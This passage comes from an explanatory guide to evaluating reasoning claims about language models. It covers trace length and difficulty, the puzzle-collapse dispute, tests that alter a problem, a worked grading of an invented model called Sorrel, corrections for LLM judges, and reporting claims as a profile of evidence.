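Long traces can also be a sign of failure. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalyzed data on grid puzzles that both people and models had attempted. Puzzles that took people longer tended to get longer traces from models, but the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. Among people who attempted the same puzzle, successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones. Models' failed traces, by contrast, were on average about 2.2 times as long as their successful ones, and models still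 differed from people after Wang adjusted for the puzzle.

Wang had only one attempt per model on each puzzle, so the adjusted comparison is between different models on the same puzzle and can't show whether a given model is more likely to fail a puzzle when it writes more. The link between trace length and wrong answers also varies by model. On a set of competition mathematics problems, *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that unusually long traces were associated with wrong answers in DeepSeek-R1. There was hardly any such association in Qwen3-30B-Thinking, where the longest tenth of traces had 84.4% right answers, only a few points below its best tenth.

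If a model's failed attempts are longer than its successful ones, its average trace will get longer on hard problems, where it fails more often, even if its successful attempts do not. Evaluators should therefore plot length against difficulty separately for right and wrong answers, and for each model.

The length of a model's output can't show whether the model did something different on hard problems or just did more of the same. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) measured how direct a path models' internal values took as the models wrote, and adjusted for length. In competitive programming, directness was still related to difficulty in all six reasoning models, with a median correlation of 0.41, compared with −0.04 in matched models without reasoning training. The relationship was weaker in other subjects.

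### The dispute over models that write less on hard puzzles

The best-known evidence against the prediction comes from the puzzles of Shojaee and colleagues. As the puzzles grew, models at first wrote longer traces. The traces then became shorter near the size at which accuracy fell to almost zero, although the models were mostly well below their token limits. This shortening was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini and mildest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted it as a limit on how far reasoning effort can scale. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) suggested instead that the models had implicitly recognized that they could not finish, and token counts alone are consistent with both explanations.

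Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiment. In one puzzle, models had to get pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions. They were marked as failing even on versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. In the Tower of Hanoi, models sometimes wrote that they would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. Lawsen estimated that each move takes ten tokens, so a 64,000-token limit would allow at most 12 or 13 disks. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, the models did very well with 15 disks.

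The criticism of the river puzzle was correct, and the revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* uses only smaller cases of it and drops Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But answer length doesn't explain the main result, because accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, and an eight-disk solution has only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate. The first error typically came around move 40. The program test is also inconclusive, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model may remember the code. Lawsen also ran only a few trials.

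Shojaee and colleagues found that models failed at about the same size even when the prompt contained the algorithm. This suggests that the difficulty was in carrying out many steps, not in finding the method. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, explain such failures by small errors that accumulate over a long task until one of them changes the output. Their formula relates accuracy a to the length of the task, c, through a noise rate r and a number q of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

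a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

With a noise rate of r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. On a graph this would look like a sudden collapse, although the noise rate never changes. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in many cases, deviated in some and failed completely in one.

Accumulating errors could explain the falling accuracy, but not the shorter traces. The shorter traces still need an explanation, at least for the early 2025 models that Shojaee and colleagues tested. Models from late 2026 are much stronger, so the puzzle sizes at which the older ones failed are a poor guide to current limits.

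The number of moves is also a risky measure of a puzzle's difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Hanoi puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river puzzle that takes 11. Lawsen points out that each Hanoi move is easy to choose. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large river puzzles are rare online, so models may have seen few of them in training. Either way, it is safer to compare trace lengths within one type of puzzle than across types.

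### Changing the concept or only its surroundings

A model may adjust its effort well and still draw the wrong conclusion when a problem changes. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, propose testing this with two kinds of alteration. A concept-preserving alteration changes the surface of a problem but keeps the relation that determines the solution, so the model's behavior should stay the same or change predictably. A concept-changing alteration modifies that relation, and the answer should change to match.

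Changing the dolphin's length to 40 feet preserves the concept and makes the answer 30%. Having a quarter more remoras arrive, instead of a quarter leaving, changes the concept. The 20 remoras then have a combined length of 20 feet, or 33.3% of the dolphin's original 60-foot length.

Kim and Kim illustrate the method with ARC-AGI, a family of tests built on colored grids. In its first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Suppose that in every pair, each colored cell falls to the bottom of its column. In the test grid below, B is a blue cell and a dot is an empty one:

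```
Test grid     Cells fall     Shape falls
              separately     as one piece

B B .         . . .          . . .
B . .         . . .          . . .
. . .         B . .          B B .
. . .         B B .          B . .
```

The middle grid is the correct answer. For a concept-preserving change, the evaluator can make every blue cell green in both the example pairs and the test grid, and the cells should land in the same places. For a concept-changing one, the evaluator can keep the test grid and replace the example pairs with ones in which connected cells fall as a single rigid piece. The correct answer is then the grid on the right, where the upper-right cell of the shape still has an empty space beneath it.

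The two changes have to be used together:

| Original | Recolored | New rule | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | The model follows the rule in the examples |
| Right | Right | Cells still fall separately | It applies a familiar rule and ignores the new examples |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong in a new way | It depends on the colors, or its answers are unstable |

Tests of stability and responsiveness are both needed, because a model can look stable by ignoring the examples or look responsive by changing its answer at random.

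Kim and Kim's own illustration uses three existing ARC-AGI puzzles. In the first, colored cells fall. The second adds a gray background, and in the third, a connected shape moves as one piece. Kim and Kim acknowledge that these puzzles are not a controlled set. A model that failed only the third might have had trouble with something other than the new rule. The constructed example changes only the example pairs.

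Even a small change to a problem can alter more than the evaluator intended. If the color of a cell determines how it moves, recoloring the grid changes the concept. A new rule may also be harder to infer, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the change. Kim and Kim therefore ask evaluators to write down, before they look at the model's answer, what they are preserving, what they are changing and which response they expect. They also recommend several matched versions of each problem, all with the same budget.

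### Revising a hypothesis or trying again

A model can also receive new evidence while working on a single problem. Suppose the model has seen one example pair and proposes that "each cell falls separately and keeps its color". The evaluator then shows it a second pair, in which a cell stays attached to its neighbor despite the empty space below it. This contradicts the claim that cells fall separately, but not the claim that they keep their color. A good revision would be that connected cells fall together and keep their color. If the model instead proposes that cells move to the right and turn red, it has changed its hypothesis without responding to the evidence.

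Kim and Kim work through a case from ARC-AGI-3, a version of the test in which the player has to discover the rules of a game by acting. In this game, the player moves an object by controlling two endpoints, one white and one dark gray. The model has concluded that the white endpoint can move and the dark gray one is fixed. The evaluator saves the game at this point and continues it in four ways:

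| What happens next | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| A click on the dark gray endpoint makes the two endpoints swap roles | Drop the claim that the dark gray endpoint is fixed |
| A click on an empty cell moves the white endpoint there | Keep the claim that the white endpoint can move |
| A click on an obstacle moves neither endpoint | Keep the whole hypothesis |
| The model receives no new evidence | Continue with the same budget |

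All four continuations share the same history, so earlier differences between runs can't explain a later difference in behavior. The last one is needed because a model can succeed after a failure just by trying again. If it solves a puzzle on 20% of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in four more attempts is 59% by the pass@k formula. A developer who gives the model feedback after a failure and then reports 59% success within four attempts has shown no benefit from the feedback.

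To measure the benefit, the evaluator starts several groups of runs from the same failed attempt and gives each group four more attempts, with the same tools and the same number of tokens. Imagine these results:

| Information after the failed attempt | Solved within four more attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| An irrelevant observation | 60% |
| "That answer is wrong" | 64% |
| An example that contradicts the hypothesis | 85% |

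Resampling alone explains the 59%. Telling the model that its answer is wrong adds five points, which could come from ruling out one answer. On a question with four options, ruling one out would raise the success rate of a random guess from 25% to 33%. The further 21 points are evidence that the model used the content of the example. If the last group had also received twice as many tokens, the extra tokens could explain part of the gain. Several runs of each version would show how much the percentages vary by chance.

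The evaluator should also compare the model's hypotheses before and after the new evidence, to see whether the contradicted part is the one that changed. Kim and Kim accept any decision the evaluator can observe, such as a program, a plan or a move in a game, as evidence of the hypothesis, so outsiders can test closed models without access to a private trace. However, a move may reveal only part of what led to it. Kim and Kim offer the method as a complement to scores and checked traces, and they have not yet published a comparison of models that uses it.

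## Assigning the grade, and where a single scale fails

An evaluator who has scored the answers, checked the steps and tested how the model responds to changes still has to decide which claims the results support. The evaluator can turn the levels that Nwadike and colleagues propose into a series of questions, each paired with the strongest claim that its answer would support.

### Seven questions, in order

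The evaluator should start by writing down the claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that benchmarks were meant to replace broad claims about artificial general intelligence with measurements on narrow tasks, and that researchers now use benchmark scores to make broad claims again. A more abstract claim has to meet more conditions.

| Question | Strongest sentence if the answer is yes | Place on the scale |
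|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the report give a score and the test conditions? | "The model answered X% of the questions on this test correctly." | Level 0 |
| 2. Were the problems new to the model? | "It solves about X% of new problems of this type." | Level 0 |
| 3. Can readers see the original traces? | "It writes out steps before it answers." | Level 1 |
| 4. Did a named checker test every step? | "This checker found no fault in X% of its traces." | Level 2 |
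| 5. Did edits to key steps change the answer as predicted, and much more often than irrelevant edits changed it? | "Its answers to these problems depend at least partly on the steps it writes." | Faithfulness addition |
| 6. Did the evaluator measure accuracy at several limits on tokens or steps? | "It needs about N tokens to solve X% of these problems." | Halting addition |
| 7. Did the answers stay the same or change as they should when the problem changed? | "Its method carries over to changes of this kind." | None |

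A "no" doesn't always end the procedure. Readers who can't see the original traces can't check the steps, so a "no" to question 3 usually settles question 4 as well. But outsiders can still vary the problem, so they may be able to answer question 7 even when the trace is hidden.

### One model, graded from start to finish

Sorrel is an invented model that solves school word problems like the one about the dolphin. It scores 90% on a public test and 78% (156 of 200) on newly generated problems of the same type. Sorrel writes its steps in a fixed format, and a program checks whether each step uses the right quantities and calculates correctly.

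| | Every step passes | At least one step fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 104 | 52 | 156 |
| Wrong answer | 6 | 38 | 44 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

For Question 1, the evaluator can say that Sorrel answered 90% of the public questions correctly. For Question 2, the evaluator can estimate that it solves about 78% of new problems from this generator, with a 95% interval of roughly 72% to 83%. If the public test also had 200 questions, chance would rarely produce a 12-point gap, but the new problems might be harder. Długosz and colleagues warn against both concluding too early that models can't reason and overrating them based on contaminated tests. The evaluator should therefore report both scores and name contamination as one possible cause of the gap.

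On steps, the report reaches Level 1 because the developer publishes the traces, and Level 2 because the program checks them. All steps pass in 110 of the 200 traces, so the verified solution rate is 55%. Only 104 problems, or 52%, have both a right answer and a verified trace. The table doesn't give the share of individual steps that pass, so the evaluator has to report that separately.

Of the 156 right answers, 52 lack a verified trace. The evaluator re-reads those 52 traces and finds that 12 contain an error that the conclusion depends on. In the other 40, the conclusion still follows without the faulty step. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* found a much lower proportion in physics, two of 24, but people in its pilot disagreed most about errors made while exploring. Whoever re-reads Sorrel's traces therefore needs to have a rule for abandoned attempts before starting.

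The re-reading should add to the 55% rather than replace it. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) similarly advises evaluators of medical answers to keep the original ratings and rescore every affected response if they change the scoring rules after seeing some responses. Nobody re-read Sorrel's 104 verified traces, so the evaluator can say only that at least 12 of the 156 right answers came with an argument that does not support them.

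**Dependence.** Sorrel's intervention faithfulness rate is 0.40, and irrelevant edits change its answer 5% of the time. These results support the sentence for question 5. They don't show that 40% of Sorrel's answers depend on its steps, because Sorrel may have noticed and corrected some of the remaining edits.

The evaluator ran no tests for questions 6 and 7. Sorrel's report therefore reaches Level 2 with the faithfulness addition, and it supports no claim about how Sorrel adjusts its effort or handles a changed concept.

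### Verified traces with wrong answers

Six traces passed every check and still came with a wrong answer. There are several possible reasons, and the evaluator has to read the traces to find out which apply:

- The checker may not test the operation. In the dolphin problem, a trace could add 12 remoras to 12 inches instead of multiplying, and go on to 24 inches, 2 feet and 3.3%. Each step uses the right quantities and calculates correctly. The program that Puduppully and colleagues used has exactly this gap.
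- Sorrel may have copied the result wrongly, for instance by working out 20% and then answering 25%.
- The trace may have left out a case that the problem required, although every line in it is true.
- The answer key may be wrong, in which case Sorrel was right.

If a faulty key explains two of the six verified traces marked wrong, Sorrel's accuracy rises to 79%. If untested operations explain all six, the verified solution rate falls to 52%. It could fall further, because some of the 104 verified traces with right answers may contain the same fault without it changing the result. The evaluator should then fix the checker and rerun it on all 200 traces, since removing only the six known failures would leave any hidden ones in the count.

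### From the results to a headline

An overclaiming headline for Sorrel might be "New AI reasons like a mathematician, scoring 90% with verified logic". The 90% comes from the test that Sorrel may have seen. "Verified" applies to only slightly more than half of the traces, and nothing in the evaluation compares Sorrel's methods with a mathematician's.

A defensible headline is "Sorrel solves 78% of new word problems, and 55% of its written solutions pass a step-by-step check". The first paragraph of the article could add that edits to key steps changed the answer as predicted 40% of the time, compared with 5% for irrelevant edits. It should also mention the 12 right answers with unsound arguments.

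Researchers make a less obvious version of the same mistake. Kearns observes that they mostly report benchmark results as if a score and a capability were the same thing. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, examined the related habit of calling a model "state of the art" because it has the best average score. Readers may take the phrase to mean that the model leads by a large margin, wins on most tasks, and would still lead without a few favorable datasets. Oh tested these assumptions on ten public leaderboards and found that at least one assumption failed in more than half of the comparisons between top models.

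Oh's remedy needs no new experiments. Authors can write "ranks first on this benchmark" and add how often the model wins and by how much, since readers may take even "ranks first" as a claim of general superiority. Similarly, for Sorrel, "55% of its written solutions pass" is better than "its reasoning is verified", but readers also need to know what the program checked.

Jiang and colleagues use the phrase "expressed clinical reasoning" for the use of information, justifications and proposed decisions shown in a response. A score on their rubric is a judgment about one response to one case, not direct evidence of the model's internal process, its general clinical competence or any benefit to patients. "Expressed reasoning" would suit Sorrel too, because the step checker read only what Sorrel wrote.

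### When the developer withholds the trace

Suppose Sorrel's developer publishes only summaries of the traces. Outsiders can generate their own problems and confirm the 78%, but they can't confirm the 55% or the 0.40. An outside evaluator's report drops to Level 0, and the strongest claim the evaluator can make is "Sorrel solves about 78% of new problems of this type, and its developer reports that 55% of its traces pass a step check".

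Outsiders could run the checker on the summaries, but the result would apply only to the summaries. Even if 90% of them passed, the summarizer might have removed false steps that Sorrel wrote. The developer could restore the Level 2 grade by giving an independent evaluator the raw traces, even if the public never sees them.

### When another model checks the steps

If a language model judges Sorrel's traces, the report stays at Level 2, although Nwadike and colleagues want authors to treat the evidence as weaker. How much weaker depends on the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction for a similar problem, in which a model grades answers. It can be applied to traces as well. Let p be the share of traces the judge passes, q₁ the share of sound traces it passes, and q₀ the share of flawed traces it rejects. The estimated share of sound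 traces is

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 55% of Sorrel's traces, and that on a sample that experts also graded, it passed 90% of the sound traces and rejected 70% of the flawed ones. The corrected rate is (0.55 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1), or about 42%. The raw figure was too high because the judge passed many flawed traces.

The correction's accuracy depends on the expert-graded sample. If that sample contained 100 flawed traces, the judge's true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 78%, which would put Sorrel's corrected rate between about 30% and 49%. As a judge's performance approaches chance, the denominator approaches zero and the estimate becomes useless. The formula also assumes that the judge is as accurate on Sorrel's traces as on the sample. Judges miss more flaws when the answer is right, so the evaluator should estimate the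 error rates separately for traces with right and wrong answers.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) asks authors to publish both error rates with confidence intervals, and to state whether they measured those rates separately for each model. When two models are almost tied, a modest remaining bias can make the wrong one appear better. If the judge is poor, authors should weaken the claim rather than look for the correction that gives the most favorable result. For Sorrel, a suitable sentence would be "a model judge passed 55% of the traces, and after correction for its errors we estimate that about 42% are sound".

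A judge can also be much harsher than an answer key. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, had GPT-5.4 examine 195 geometry traces with right answers, without telling it which answers were right. It found 12 supported by the given facts, refuted 181 and was uncertain about two. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked. But about 12% of the refutations concerned facts about the figure that the text did not fully settle, so the judge may have been too strict. Yue and Qu call such verdicts validity evidence, not "a proof certificate", and that description fits the verdicts of any model judge.

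### When the task is to write a proof

Suppose instead that each of the 200 problems asks for a formal proof, and a proof assistant accepts 110 of Sorrel's attempts. Accuracy and the verified solution rate are now the same measurement, 55%, because a proof with a failed step is a wrong answer. Cases like the earlier 52, with a right answer and a failed trace, can't arise. For this reason, Nwadike and colleagues consider such tasks especially suitable for Level 2.

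The score is lower than 78%, but it supports a stronger claim: "Sorrel wrote valid proofs of 55% of these formal statements". This is Level 2 evidence about the proofs but only Level 0 evidence about any private trace Sorrel wrote while looking for them, because the evaluator tested that trace only through its result. A single report can therefore have two levels, and the author has to say which text the checker read.

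### What a benchmark has to supply

The evaluator could grade Sorrel so precisely only because the test was built for it. Nwadike and colleagues recommend that any benchmark sold as a test of reasoning supply the following:

- **An instance generator**, with some of its random seeds held back, so that evaluators can produce new problems of the same type.
- **A checker**, so that every paper computes validity in the same way.
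- **A trace format**, such as proof steps, symbolic states or tool logs, that a program can divide into steps and compare across models.
- **Rules on budgets and settings**, so that every report states the limits on tokens or steps, the sampling settings and the available tools. Ideally, reports also give accuracy at several limits.

The trace format must allow traces of any length. Nwadike and colleagues object to studies that fix the number of steps at three or five, because a search needs more steps on harder problems.

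The iGSM word problems used by Puduppully and colleagues already come with the first three. iGSM's creators estimate that its generator can produce more than 90 trillion solution templates, even if problems that differ only in numbers, names or wording count as one.

These requirements are harder to meet in other subjects. Experts wrote the questions in Humanity's Last Exam by hand, and a program can't generate more like the one about Saint Sebastian and the porcupine. A step checker for the exam would have to cover art history as well as quantum physics. New competitions can provide fresh problems without a generator, and expert graders can check steps in place of a program, but both are slow and expensive.

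A generator doesn't fully solve contamination either. Secret seeds protect individual problems, but a developer can run a public generator millions of times and train on the output. Sorrel's 78% would be weaker evidence of reasoning if its developer had done this, so a report on fresh problems should state whether the model was trained on problems from the same generator.

### Does more process evidence always rank higher?

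Nwadike and colleagues rank claims by how much of the process the evaluation exposes and tests. Kim and Kim reject a ranking and instead distinguish evidence about outcomes, traces, the quality of steps, the resources a model used, and its efficiency compared with people. In their view, each kind supports a different class of claims, and none is a more complete version of another. For instance, evaluators have to check separately whether a model's steps were sound and whether it needed 1,000 attempts to find its answer.

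The levels form a sensible order within one evaluation. Level 1 adds traces to the Level 0 results, and Level 2 adds checks to the traces, so each level includes everything in the one before. Readers would have known less from Sorrel's 78% alone.

A higher level does not always mean stronger evidence when reports come from different evaluations. Suppose the developer of a rival to Sorrel reports 90% on an old public test and has a language model judge the traces. The judge passes 82% of sound traces and 78% of flawed ones, so if a trace has an even chance of being sound, a pass raises that chance to only 51%. This report is formally at Level 2. A report with only Sorrel's score on 200 fresh problems would be at Level 0, yet it would be better evidence of how well the model handles problems it hasn't seen. The guide's text warns about model judges, but the warning does not change the level.

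The levels also require no minimum score. Puduppully and colleagues trained one small model on traces copied from unrelated problems. It correctly answered 82% of problems with up to 15 operations, but none of its traces was valid, because each described quantities from some other problem. A model trained to give only answers scored 88% on the same range. A paper about the first model would reach Level 2 even though the model's verified solution rate was zero.

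This is a flaw only if readers take the level as praise for the model. Oh points to GRADE, a framework that medical researchers use to rate the quality of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. A well-run trial can be strong evidence that a drug doesn't work. Likewise, a Level 2 report with a rate of zero is strong evidence against the claim that a model writes sound solutions. Authors should avoid phrases such as "Level 2 reasoning" and always state the rate next to the level.

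### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

A standard based on written steps may give a model no credit for work it does internally. Nwadike and colleagues accept that reasoning can be internal, and compare such a model to Stephen Hawking, who could still reason after he lost the ability to speak, though other people needed a device to follow his reasoning. An evaluator likewise needs something to observe, and outsiders can't inspect the weights or internal values of many leading models.

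They also argue that a model can do only limited work internally, because it can take only so many sequential steps before each token. Designs that feed their internal state back into themselves seem to avoid this limit, but developers usually fix the number of rounds in advance to keep training stable and efficient.

The first argument is a good reason to ask for traces, but not to count their absence against a model. The second applies to problems that need more steps than the model can take internally. A large model may well solve the dolphin problem internally, and as models improve, they may solve more problems without writing much. Trace-based grades could then give less evidence about the strongest models on problems of ordinary length.

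Invalid traces can also hide useful work. Puduppully and colleagues trained another small model on traces in which the first 10% of the sentences were scrambled. None of the traces it wrote passed the checker, but it answered 84% of problems with 20 operations correctly, about the same as the 83% for the model trained on clean traces. The model trained on unrelated traces got 17% right. Both models with invalid traces have a verified solution rate of zero, so that rate alone can't distinguish a model that solves problems while writing partly unreadable traces from one whose traces have nothing to do with the problem. Puduppully and colleagues caution that an invalid trace does not rule out useful internal reasoning.

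Tests that change the problem are fairer to such models. Kim and Kim note that some systems may never state a hypothesis, but an evaluator can still observe their programs, moves or answers. If Sorrel wrote no steps, these tests could still show that its answers follow the rule in the problem and stay the same when irrelevant details change. The current scale has no grade for that evidence.

Others object that a model's trace may not reflect how it reached the answer. Nwadike and colleagues reply that researchers should measure this faithfulness and try to improve it, and they cite training methods that make answers depend more on the written steps. This is a reasonable research program, but a report can reach Level 2 of the scale without any test of faithfulness.

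Another objection is that real reasoning requires a world model, an internal simulation for predicting what would happen. The guide replies that this confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs. Mathematics and logic puzzles, for example, have explicit rules and don't require experience of the physical world. This reply works for Sorrel's word problems but is less convincing for a robot or a planning agent, whose steps may be valid only if its predictions are accurate.

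### A hierarchy with two ladders

*The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) proposes a broader hierarchy of evidence for checking AI systems, inspired by the evidence levels used in medicine. The paper is mainly about bias, but the hierarchy also covers accuracy and robustness. It uses separate scales for internal validity (I1 to I4), which is whether a system's behavior comes from its intended design, and external validity (E1 to E5), which is whether the behavior holds up in other settings.

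| Level | Internal validity | External validity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scores on particular datasets | Simulations and synthetic tests |
| 2 | Checks across the design process | Public benchmarks |
| 3 | Formal proofs and analysis of the system's logic | Trials in realistic settings |
| 4 | Combined evidence on performance, robustness, bias and uncertainty | Tests that link internal mechanisms to results |
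| 5 | | Continuous monitoring in use |

Two ladders are better than a single scale because a system can do well on one and badly on the other. A proof about a system's logic doesn't show that hospital staff will use it correctly, and a system can run smoothly for years without anyone knowing why it works. The guide's scale has nothing like E3 or E5, so Sorrel could reach Level 2 without ever helping a student.

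But the order within a ladder depends on the question. Sorrel's 90% on the public test belongs at E2, and its 78% on the 200 generated problems belongs at E1 because that test is synthetic, so the 90% ranks as better evidence. Maghool and Ceravolo put synthetic tests at the bottom because artificial conditions lack the variety of real use. That is a sound reason if the question is how Sorrel will perform in a classroom, but the generated problems are better evidence of whether Sorrel has memorized the public test.

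The hierarchy is also unfinished. Maghool and Ceravolo call it a first attempt, and they mention a level I5 that isn't on the internal validity ladder.

### A profile in place of one grade

If no single order suits every question, an evaluator can report the results separately. Yue and Qu do this for a small model that made 16 attempts at each of 441 hard geometry problems. On average, an attempt had a 24.2% chance of being right. At least one attempt was right for 68.9% of the problems, but a selection method that combined a second model's scores with voting picked the right answer for only 38.0%. They report the verdicts on the 195 traces separately and warn that the traces were selected, so the 12 supported ones don't give a rate for everything the model writes. A developer who published only the 68.9% would leave out how hard it is to choose the right attempt and how few of those traces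 were supported.

A combined score can hide the same kind of information. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) uses human graders, who give each mathematics solution up to seven points for covering the expected steps and three for the right answer, before any penalties. A solution that covers every step but reaches a wrong answer gets seven points, the same as one that reaches the right answer but covers only four-sevenths of the steps. The paper also reports the process scores separately, and they show that 66 of 996 right answers earned three or fewer of the seven process points.

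Jiang and colleagues score seven areas of clinical performance separately, including factual accuracy, diagnosis and communication. They also flag errors that break a safety requirement set in advance, and good scores elsewhere can't remove the flag. They have not yet tested whether raters would agree on the scores. A flag like this would still be useful for grading reasoning claims, because a high accuracy score shouldn't offset Sorrel's 12 load-bearing errors.

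Yue and Qu's supplement also lists each claim with its direct evidence and its scope. A similar table for Sorrel would look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Solves new word problems | 156 of 200 right | Supported for problems from this generator |
| Writes correct steps | 110 of 200 traces pass | Supported for about half the traces, by a checker that may not test operations |
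| Reaches right answers through sound arguments | 12 load-bearing errors among 52 re-read traces | At least 12 exceptions among 156 right answers |
| Relies on its written steps | 0.40, against 0.05 for irrelevant edits | Partly supported |
| Works longer on harder problems | None | Untested |
| Adapts when the concept changes | None | Untested |

A profile is harder to compare across models than a single grade, and a developer can quote the best row and ignore the rest. Kim and Kim accept combined scores for comparison if the separate results come first. Fixing the rows before the evaluation would make selective quotation easier to spot, especially if untested claims stayed in the table.

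Medicine has a precedent in CONSORT, a checklist of what authors must disclose about how they ran a clinical trial. Oh credits CONSORT and GRADE with improving practice through honest reporting of existing experiments. Oh also argues that conferences have to require something similar, because otherwise cautious authors lose out to bolder ones. For reasoning claims, a required profile would be more useful than a required level. The level could remain as a short label for how far the evaluator tested the written steps, since that is the only question on which it ranks claims well.
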